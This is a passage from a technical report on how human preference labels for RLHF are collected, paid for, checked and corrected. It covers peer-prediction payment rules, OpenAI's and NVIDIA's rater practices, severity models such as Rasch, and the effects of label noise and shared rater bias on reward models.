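A payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium may also have other equilibria. The table shows the average payment per item when all raters follow the same strategy. The payments for peer prediction use Miller and colleagues' figures, and the rest use the examples above, in which raters are right 80% of the time and half of the outputs are flawed. In the last column, raters choose the longer of two outputs, or call an output good if it is in the longer half.

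| Payment rule | Honest answers | Always the same answer | Judging by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peer prediction | −0.63 | −0.34 | −0.55 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| *Carrot and Stick* | 0.24 | 0 | 0.67 |

The two newer rules remove the reward for always giving the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium of their rule if each item has even a small probability of going to a rater who is certain to be honest and is more accurate than chance. For rankings, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* recommends shuffling and rephrasing the outputs for each rater, so that raters can't match each other by always choosing the one on the left.

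Every rule in the table can still reward raters for judging by something easy to see, such as length. Raters could do this without conspiring if they noticed that length is obvious and expected others to notice it too. A developer could discourage it with gold items in which the longer output is clearly worse, but the project would then need known answers again.

Another objection is that raters may not understand these rules. Miller and colleagues reply that raters don't need to do the calculations themselves if they trust the developer to do them correctly. But Danz and colleagues found frequent errors even after fully explaining a scoring rule, and rules that depend on other people's answers are harder to explain. Just telling raters that honesty pays is also untrue whenever the rule's assumptions fail. Still, some raters do respond to such payments, as Shaw and colleagues' workers did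 when they had to anticipate their peers' answers.

### Different tastes

Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that their rule may fail when tastes are polarised. In their example, a rater likes the newest phone features but is paid according to the answers of two people who prefer cheap, reliable phones. If the rater knows what the other two like, reporting the others' preference may pay better than answering honestly.

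The rater who prefers B and expects 70% of others to choose A has the same problem, because simple agreement rewards reporting A. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also rewards A if each answer is equally common across unrelated pairs, and *Carrot and Stick* does if the rater expects others to rank the outputs A, C, B. The truth serum can still reward B, because it compares B's popularity with what people predicted. Checking raters against their own earlier answers also avoids pressure to match the majority.

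### Raters who want to sway the result

Some raters may care more about changing the AI system than about being paid. Suppose five raters each state the probability that output A is better, and the developer averages their answers. Four of the raters average 40%. The fifth rater, who believes the probability is 60%, can raise the group's average to 44% by answering honestly or to 52% by answering 100%.

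Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study this problem over many rounds of labelling. A single exaggerated answer usually moves the median less than the mean. But in Hao and Duan's model, raters want their own answer to be the one that counts, so using the median leads them to converge on a common answer that may not match what any of them believes.

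Hao and Duan instead give each rater a weight and update it after customers have used the system and shown which outputs they prefer:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the rater's stated probability and the customers' preference, which is recorded as 1 or 0. A rater who believes the probability is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%. For five raters and 100 rounds, the formula gives an α of roughly 0.12. With α at 0.12, an honest rater would finish with about seven times the weight of one who exaggerated like this in every round.

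They prove that honesty maximises a rater's total expected weight, and among simulated raters, the most accurate gained the most influence. But the method requires customers to supply an answer for every pair, and it assumes that raters value influence in general. A rater who cares about only one political topic could be accurate on everything else and use the resulting weight to misreport on that topic.

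### When agreement is the right aim

Whether a developer should want raters to agree depends on what the labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide, provide independent evidence, or, as representatives of the public, have the authority to decide how the system should behave.

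If annotators are meant to apply the developer's judgement, their thresholds should match the developer's. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and said they were aligning it to their own preferences. Agreement between annotators is a useful sign here, but paying for it brings annotators closer to one another, not necessarily to the developer. If they all pass mildly rude replies that the developer wants flagged, the payment rewards their shared mistake. Gold items labelled by the developer are a more direct test.

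Annotators judging a question of fact, such as whether a calculation is right, should also tend to agree. The right threshold for reporting an error then depends on how common errors are and how harmful misses and false alarms are. Paying for agreement can help if annotators' mistakes are mostly independent, but it can also discourage an expert from reporting an error that everyone else missed.

Annotators may instead give evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether people would find a joke offensive. Coyne argues that developers should not use agreement or gold labels to validate these answers, and should keep the proportions of different answers instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. The pool should be representative, and annotators should apply their own thresholds unless the developer chose them for their skill at judging what others think. If 30% of the community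 finds a joke offensive, a payment scheme that leads every annotator to call it harmless loses the information the developer wanted. The truth serum suits this case better because it rewards people for reporting a minority view they hold.

Coyne also advises against validating by agreement when annotators have the authority to decide. Their disagreement is then part of the decision, and the developer needs a fair way to settle it, such as a vote. Training such annotators to match the developer, or removing those who don't, takes away the independence that gives them authority.

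Annotators can have different roles for different questions in the same project, and Coyne recommends asking these questions separately instead of asking for a single overall judgement. For example, a developer could pay annotators based on how accurately they judge whether a medical answer contains an error, but pay a flat fee for their opinions on whether its tone is too blunt.

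## How preference-labelling projects train, check and pay raters

Companies that buy preference labels publish little about how raters produce them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The fullest descriptions come from OpenAI's projects of 2019 to 2022 and from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. These projects rely on selection, instructions, feedback and dismissal to keep raters to a standard. None of the descriptions includes a formula that ties a rater's pay to other raters' answers.

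### OpenAI's raters, 2019 to 2022

An early version of the project in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked raters to score a language model's outputs from 1 to 10 during training. The scores drifted as raters adjusted to the model's changing outputs. Good raters also used the scale differently from one another, so the team had to rescale their scores. It later asked raters to pick the best of four outputs, which doesn't depend on how strict a rater is overall. The dot experiments would lead us to expect this drift, but the paper doesn't report its size or whether raters became stricter or more lenient.

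Raters who compared outputs still applied a different standard from the researchers'. On summaries of Reddit posts, two raters picked the same output 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher did so only 38% of the time (guessing would give 25%). OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that these raters often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the trained models reflected this.

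For its next project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how it trained them. Raters began with paid practice on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the team could show raters the cases where they had disagreed. Raters could also discuss difficult comparisons with the researchers in a chat room or on video calls. Their hourly wage did not depend on any single label, but OpenAI dismissed the lowest performers, so keeping the job depended partly on agreement.

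Some of the instructions set explicit thresholds. On a seven-point accuracy scale, a summary that added even a small detail absent from the post could score at most 5, and one substantial addition brought it down to 4.

Before comparing two summaries, raters also wrote down what each seemed to mean, without having read the post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known what the post said.

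On comparisons that several people had judged, taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 72% agreement would mean that each person was right 83% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with another judge about 78% of the time. The actual gain was nearly as large, so most of the disagreement seems to come from random error rather than from a standard that raters shared and researchers rejected.

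The team also checked for drift by including comparisons between summaries from an early model and summaries written by people in most batches. Raters chose each kind at a roughly constant rate. This check would reveal a change in what raters valued, such as a growing taste for longer summaries. But it can't detect a general rise in strictness like the one that may have affected the 1–10 scores, because a rater who becomes equally strict about both summaries will still prefer the same one.

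*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by browsing the web, also reports hourly pay. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater to measure agreement. The five most productive of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, which included demonstrations of how to answer as well as comparisons, so one person's bias could have affected about a tenth of it.

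OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT partly by how closely their labels matched its own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives soft cut-offs of 75% agreement, both for flagging sensitive text and for ranking outputs. Its account of hiring doesn't give the terms of pay, but the 19 raters who answered a survey generally thought the pay was fair.

Under the InstructGPT instructions, raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even in the evaluation, a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In terms of the threshold formula, raters had to give a miss more weight when it could do more harm. A rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could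 therefore reverse a label between stages even if the outputs were the same.

InstructGPT's raters also learned more about the range of outputs than raters who see only two answers to a prompt. They saw four to nine answers to each prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them, with ties allowed.

### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

Raters for *HelpSteer* (2023) took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA raised the number of raters from 200 to about 1,000 and collected up to five sets of scores for each response. Agreement tended to be low at first. The company kept the three sets that agreed most, discarded the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of samples because their scores still differed widely.

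*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, hired and managed by two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. The guidelines stated that the two responses came from different AI models. Raters scored each response on five qualities, then chose one of six levels of preference, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and briefly explained their choice. They could search the web but not use a language model. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and NVIDIA again kept the three most similar judgments.

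| Project | Selection and training | Label | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | Paid practice with feedback, then a minimum speed and agreement rate | Nine-point comparison | 72% |
| *WebGPT* | Video and detailed instructions | Comparison with a neutral option | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Test against researchers' labels | Scores, then a ranking with ties | 73% |
| *HelpSteer2* | Removal of raters who often disagreed | Five-point scores | Kappa of 0.71 for helpfulness |
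| HelpSteer3 | Degree, work experience or language skills for specialist tasks | Six-point comparison without ties | Kappa of 0.89 |

The InstructGPT figure comes from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Cohen's kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. NVIDIA uses a version that counts large disagreements more heavily.

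HelpSteer3's high kappa is not much evidence of careful work, because it was calculated on the labels left after filtering. If five people flip coins to choose between two answers, at least three of them always agree, so keeping those three produces perfect agreement. The same thing happens to a lesser degree on a six-point scale. If five people chose a level at random for every pair, keeping the three closest answers would give a kappa of about 0.88, and none of the samples would be inconsistent enough to drop. Some HelpSteer3 pairs had only three or four raters, which leaves less room for selection. The labels clearly do contain real information, because reward models trained on them beat earlier ones on two standard tests.

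The two vendors' raters also differed in how strongly they expressed preferences. Scale AI's labels, for general, science and coding tasks, clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while Translated's labels, for tasks in languages other than English, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses.

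If the vendors' habits are responsible, a reward model trained on preference strength would learn those habits as if they were differences in quality. NVIDIA also treats a pair as a tie when the average preference rounds to zero and leaves ties out of reward-model training, so it would discard more of the pairs that cautious raters labelled.

### Scores and comparisons from the same people

Raters might agree more when they compare responses than when they score them, because a rater's general strictness affects scores but not comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 students on a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of responses. Each student scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same responses in pairs. They had an hour of training, but the instructions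 deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation. The students' grades did not depend on how well they agreed.

Comparing responses didn't clearly produce more agreement than scoring them. The kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for graded comparisons. Two raters agreed on 54% of pairs when the researchers turned their scores into preferences, and on 59% when they compared the responses directly. Differences in strictness therefore can't have been the main source of disagreement among these raters.

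The format did seem to change individual answers. A preference calculated from someone's scores matched the same person's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people agreed. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another study in which ratings and rankings implied significantly different preferences. But nobody in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment repeated a task in the same format, so we don't know how much of the mismatch was ordinary inconsistency.

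Filtering can also raise an agreement figure without changing any of the remaining labels. In the experiment, removing the 13% of comparisons with the largest disagreements raised the kappa from 0.43 to 0.72.

### Fitting raters to the reward model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge routes in a vehicle game either by the points earned so far (the points standard, which most RLHF methods assume people use) or by the quality of the decisions (the decisions standard). They showed people the relevant figure, trained them to calculate it, or reworded the question. They then trained a reward model on the labels and checked how often an AI player guided by that model played almost perfectly.

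| Change | People per group | Labels under the points standard | Labels under the decisions standard | AI player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | 39–43 | Closer | Closer | Better with both |
| Training, same game | 10 | Closer | Closer | Worse with points, better with decisions |
| Training, new game | 10 | Closer | No clear change | Better with both |
| Reworded question | 9 | Slightly closer | No clear change | Better with both |

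Labels that fit a standard more closely did not always produce a better reward model. Training people in the points standard brought their labels much closer to it, but the AI player did worse with those labels than with labels from untrained people. The team attributes this to the points standard itself, because labels that follow it may not be enough to determine the right rewards.

Rewording the question was the easiest change to make, and its effects were the hardest to predict. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards the points standard. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the team asked which route people would prefer to start with, hoping to make them think about where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the question moved their answers significantly towards the decisions standard.

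An obvious objection is that this changes people to suit the model, rather than the other way round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their values into preferences, not the values themselves. They add that even a perfect description of human preferences might be impractical to learn from.

The reply works for the game, because the researchers had told everyone what each coin and move was worth and could check the results against that. In a language-model project, nobody has a list of what each feature of an answer is worth. If training leads raters to prefer shorter answers, the developer can't easily tell whether they are expressing their own values better or have adopted the trainer's. The experiments also left out "can't tell" answers, so their results don't show whether the changes made people more reluctant to choose.

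Raters may also judge differently when they know what the labels are for. The team cites earlier experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they considered desirable.

### Group training and weekly meetings

In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two small groups of raters for ten weeks instead of using an anonymous crowd. The raters labelled 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. They had three 90-minute group training sessions, and the researchers revised the definitions in response to the raters' questions. In weekly meetings, a researcher then showed the raters how well their labels agreed and discussed cases they found difficult.

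The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. On the five qualities that an earlier crowd had also labelled, alpha was on average 0.25 higher than the crowd's, with gains ranging from 0.12 for constructive comments to 0.43 for curiosity.

The meetings may explain only part of the improvement, because the team did not randomly assign people to the two methods, and the new raters had also passed interviews and worked from different definitions. Refined definitions can help even without meetings. In two pilot studies with crowdworkers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 under the first definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 after the team refined them.

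The choice of comments also affects agreement. The team used a model to pick comments that were likely to show the qualities, and chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is higher when a quality is common. Two raters who each label 80% of items correctly have a kappa of 0.36 if half the items show the quality, but 0.17 if a tenth do. If the earlier crowd saw fewer comments with these qualities, some of the improvement would have occurred even if both groups of raters were equally skilled.

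The mix of comments also varied during the project. When batches contained many toxic comments and hardly any that showed reasoning or compassion, raters agreed less on those two qualities. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues attribute this to raters trying to find any examples they could. This resembles how people lower their threshold for calling a dot blue when blue dots become rare, although correcting for chance agreement would also have lowered the agreement scores.

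### What practice changes

Raters may also change without feedback from meetings. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again. The researchers held a question session after the first round but avoided discussing any of the texts.

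In the second round, raters took 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. Their agreement with one another barely changed, with an alpha of 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second. On average, only about 65% of the first-round labels for a technique were kept in the second round. The raters' greater confidence therefore did not mean that they had settled on a common standard.

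The total number of techniques they named also stayed almost the same, at 1,821 and 1,816, but the two groups of raters changed in opposite directions. Psychologists and communication experts went from 2.06 techniques per dialogue to 2.29, while parents, teachers and adolescents went from 2.68 to 2.51. The experts may have lowered their threshold for naming a technique and the others raised theirs. The raters may also have become better at noticing techniques or ruling them out. The data can't separate these explanations because the dialogues had no correct labels.

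DeepSeek-V3.2's overlap with the annotators' labels on other dialogues rose slightly, from 0.521 to 0.536, when its 30 labelled examples came from the second round instead of the first. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of better data. But the same annotators had labelled the test dialogues between the two rounds, so the later examples may have matched better because the annotators had settled into habits.

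### Speed, pay and removal

HelpSteer3's vendors describe their pay practices in reassuring but general terms. Scale AI says it sets pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and has a team to review pay disputes. Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews. Wang and colleagues don't report pay rates, whether raters were paid by the hour or by the task, or whether pay depended on their labels.

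Paying per task instead of by the hour rewards speed. At $1 per comparison, a rater earns $12 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $20 by spending three. Earlier experiments with online work suggest that this incentive encourages barely acceptable answers. It probably lowers raters' sensitivity most on long responses. None of the projects above compared hourly and per-task pay, so the effect on preference labels is only plausible.

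Hourly pay doesn't remove time pressure. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues paid raters $15 an hour but required them to label at least 30 comments an hour. One group was consistently faster and agreed well, so the team raised that group's pay to $18 an hour and its minimum to 40 comments. Raters also received a final bonus based on how much they had contributed. The team did not test how the minimum affected the labels. A minimum speed might make raters avoid answers that take longer to give, as people did when rejecting an AI's figure required entering the correct one.

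Discussion increases agreement. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed on 65–80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also lead people to adopt the view of whoever is most confident or senior. A label that three people settle in a meeting is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

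Removing raters who disagree also improves agreement figures, as NVIDIA found with *HelpSteer2*, but it may not improve the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the rest, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

Removing raters for low agreement can even discard the ones a project most needs. Suppose a tenth of outputs are flawed, every rater has a d' of 1.5, and most use the threshold of 2.21 that maximises accuracy. These raters miss 76% of flaws and agree with one another on 94% of outputs. A rater with a threshold of 0.75 catches three times as many flaws but agrees with the others on only 72% of outputs. A project that removes raters whose agreement is below 80% would lose this rater, and the rest would learn that they can lose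 their job for flagging too much.

A project can avoid some of these mistakes by reading the disputed cases first. OpenAI's raters surprised the researchers by preferring the first three sentences of news articles to the accompanying human-written summaries. The researchers read the raters' explanations for a sample of 143 judgements, including 20 that strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable and that the problem was in the human-written summaries.

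## Correcting labels after collection, and what errors do to a reward model

After collecting labels, a project can still adjust the scores of harsh raters, drop raters who seem unreliable, or train the reward model in a way that allows for mistakes. Each correction suits a particular kind of error and can make the labels worse when applied to another.

### Separating severity from quality

Researchers in educational testing have long studied examiners who mark more harshly than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply methods from that field to human ratings of AI outputs. Besides severity, they look at centrality, a rater's habit of staying near the middle of the scale, and its opposite, extremity.

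Suppose two raters score outputs from systems A and B on a seven-point scale, and one rater is 1.5 points harsher than the other.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater's average | 5.0 (80 outputs) | 5.5 (20 outputs) |
| Harsh rater's average | 3.5 (20 outputs) | 4.0 (80 outputs) |
| Average of all scores | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Average after adjusting for severity | 4.25 | 4.75 |

Both raters score B half a point higher than A, but A has the better raw average because the lenient rater judged most of A's outputs. Subtracting 0.75 points from each of the lenient rater's scores and adding 0.75 to each of the harsh rater's puts B ahead. If the lenient rater had scored only A and the harsh rater only B, nobody could have told whether B's scores were low because the rater was harsh or because the system was weak.

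The many-facet Rasch model does the same job for many raters and several criteria at once:

ln( P_k / P_(k−1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that an output receives score k, θ is the output's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. τ_k is the rater's own cut-point between scores k−1 and k. If one rater is equally likely to give an output a 5 or a 6, a rater with the same cut-points who is one unit more severe will, when giving one of those two scores, choose the 6 only 27% of the time. Raters who avoid the ends of the scale have widely spaced cut-points, so an output has to be much better to move from 6 to 7.

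Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's summarisation project. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and the first three sentences of each article. On raw averages, the two best language models were both trained on human-written summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both of them and the human-written summaries. One rater, who scored harshly and kept to the middle of the scale, had contributed to the low raw scores of one of the models trained with human feedback.

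This result is less certain than the two-rater example. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and a rater who is equally harsh on all of them lowers every system's score by about the same amount. The team also fitted a separate model for each system because it could not fit one model to them all. Each rater therefore has a separate severity estimate for each system, and someone who particularly dislikes one system's summaries counts as severe on that system, so adjusting for severity could remove a real opinion. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They also suggest a less risky use of the estimates, which is to find raters with unusual patterns and give them feedback.

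The cut-points can reveal a badly designed scale even when raters agree. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments with a questionnaire designed for people. On the question about violence, the models agreed well (an alpha of 0.76), but their cut-points were out of order, so at least one of the in-between answers was never the most likely, however violent the comment.

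Adjusting ratings for each annotator's severity does not correct for differences in taste. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of eight systems. Each extra emoji raised one annotator's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's. Leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked system in two of three cases.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that standard versions of the model also give each rater a single severity for the whole project, although raters may change as they work. If a rater is half a unit too harsh in the first half of a project and half a unit too lenient in the second, the estimated severity is about zero and the model corrects nothing.

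A shift in severity that all raters share is even harder to find. The formula depends on θ − ρ, so adding one unit to both every rater's severity and every output's quality changes none of the predicted scores. A developer needs gold items to detect the shift.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

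To test the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, the team used PluriHarms and a broader measure. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings varied as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half. The team then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Of the 150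 prompts, 17 is 11% and the total of 28 is 19%, so the published figure may combine the two.

The ratio can also penalise careful raters, because Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about fraud 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another scores them 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. If random sets of either rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the first rater has a ratio of 1 and the second a ratio of 0.03. The filter would remove the first rater, who may be better at telling mild requests from serious ones.

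The themes may explain part of the 13-point gap. In the team's statistical model, annotators' traits left some of the variation in the ratio unexplained. Differences between themes made up about half of this remaining variation, and differences between annotators only about a ninth. Ratings in the most alarming themes may vary little because most are close to 100.

The 13-point gap could come from random answers or from a more lenient standard, so the gap alone doesn't show which of these filtering removes. Someone who answers at random half the time would give a prompt that deserves 76 an average score of 63. But random answers would also raise the scores of mild prompts, whereas a more lenient standard would lower scores across most of the range. A developer could therefore check whether the raters it plans to remove score mild prompts higher or lower than the other raters do. If they score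 nearly everything lower, removing them has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off for "harmful". PluriHarms asked people to judge by their own values, so a lenient standard there is not a mistake.

Repeating identical items tests consistency better, because a rater who separates mild prompts from serious ones can still give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

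### Swapped preferences and reversed labels

Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* tested whether people notice when someone else changes their preference. Fifty participants from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. On the page after four of these pairs, Wu presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

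The experiment casts doubt on written explanations as a check on quality, since many people wrote plausible reasons for a choice they had not made. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, so the original label could still have been sound. The page showed only one response, and participants counted as noticing only if they explicitly said it was the wrong one. Some gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

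In a separate experiment, Wu reversed random labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs halved when 16% of labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred output scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed, and fell to chance only at 50%.

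Random reversals, such as those from a careless annotator guessing, bring every preference closer to an even split without changing which output is ahead. If 80% of honest labels favour A and a fifth of all labels are reversed, 68% still favour A, and A's lead in Bradley-Terry score drops from 1.39 to 0.75. With unlimited data, the reward model would still rank every pair correctly as long as fewer than half the labels were reversed, so a smaller score gap doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned the wrong preferences.

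Real datasets are limited, and label noise makes a reward model rely more on simple cues such as length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Wu also used the smaller reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. The benefit of choosing this way shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50%.

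If a developer knows the error rate, ε, it can correct for random reversals during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the AI system on preference labels without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the reversed label ] / (1 − 2ε)

If 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed one a weight of −0.33. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss that correct labels would have produced.

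The error rate in preference labels is hard to know. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software to flag suspect labels, which made up 4% of the labels in HelpSteer and 39% in HH-RLHF. Some flagged labels may be honest minority opinions.

Wu also found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

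### Errors that raters share

Raters who share a bias towards one kind of output also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but those mistakes all favour that kind of output. For example, the raters in the earlier example of golden questions add one point to the score of any cautious reply. The table shows how often such raters choose the bolder of two replies when it is truly better.

| Bolder reply's true lead | No errors | 20% of labels randomly reversed | Shared lean of one point |
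|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 88% |

A reward model trained on the randomly reversed labels still ranks both pairs correctly, but one trained on the leaning raters' labels ranks the close pair wrongly. Collecting more of their labels makes that wrong ranking more certain.

Checking the reward model against further labels from the same raters would favour the worse dataset. On the close pair, the model trained on leaning labels agrees with 62% of new labels from the leaning raters, because it scores the cautious reply higher and they choose that reply more often. The model trained on randomly reversed labels agrees with 57% of new labels with the same kind of random errors. On the clear pair, the figures are 88% and 77%.

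Afsharrad and colleagues found that shifting labels by one level barely affected their reward model. Each altered label was equally likely to move towards either output, so this result doesn't show that a reward model can withstand a lean that raters share. Adjustable cut-points could account for a constant lean towards the first output, but not for one towards cautious replies, because the cut-points don't vary with what the outputs contain. Replacing labels with completely random ones did more harm than the one-level shifts, lowering the average benchmark score from 0.84 to 0.76 when half the labels were replaced and to 0.53 when all were.

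A lean can survive averaging even if only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula:

observed preference for A = p + fδ

Here p is the usual chance of choosing A, f is the share of labels affected, and δ is the change in that chance for the affected labels. If a fifth of labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This three-point shift stays the same as more labels are collected, while the standard error falls from five points with 100 labels to half a point with 10,000.

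Training the AI system can then magnify the shift. A 53% preference for A gives it a reward 0.12 higher than B's. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds that the system produces A instead of B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds become 3.3 times as high.

Shared working conditions can make such a shift harder to measure without changing its size. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

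### Stress as a possible cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that prolonged stress could cause a shared shift of this kind by leading raters to prefer replies that immediately and unconditionally validate a user's feelings. The evidence that this work can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they have no direct evidence that stress has changed preference labels.

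They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for validating replies grows as they see more distressing content.
- The resulting models are especially validating on prompts about trauma or loneliness, but not on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical suggestions when a user is distressed.
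- Affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal when a prompt is on the border between a safety risk and a request for help.

The four predictions about models would be weak evidence even if they came true, because a company might deliberately train its model to be warm. The planned pilot would test only whether the proposed measures of validation work. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts. GPT-4o rated the new preference comparisons used to train Tulu 3, so the pilot can't show how stress affects human raters.

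Testing the first prediction, which is about the raters themselves, requires records of what each rater saw and when. A developer could then check whether preferences drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, while allowing for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. Drift would support it but would not prove that stress was the cause, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest experiments comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, subject to ethical review.
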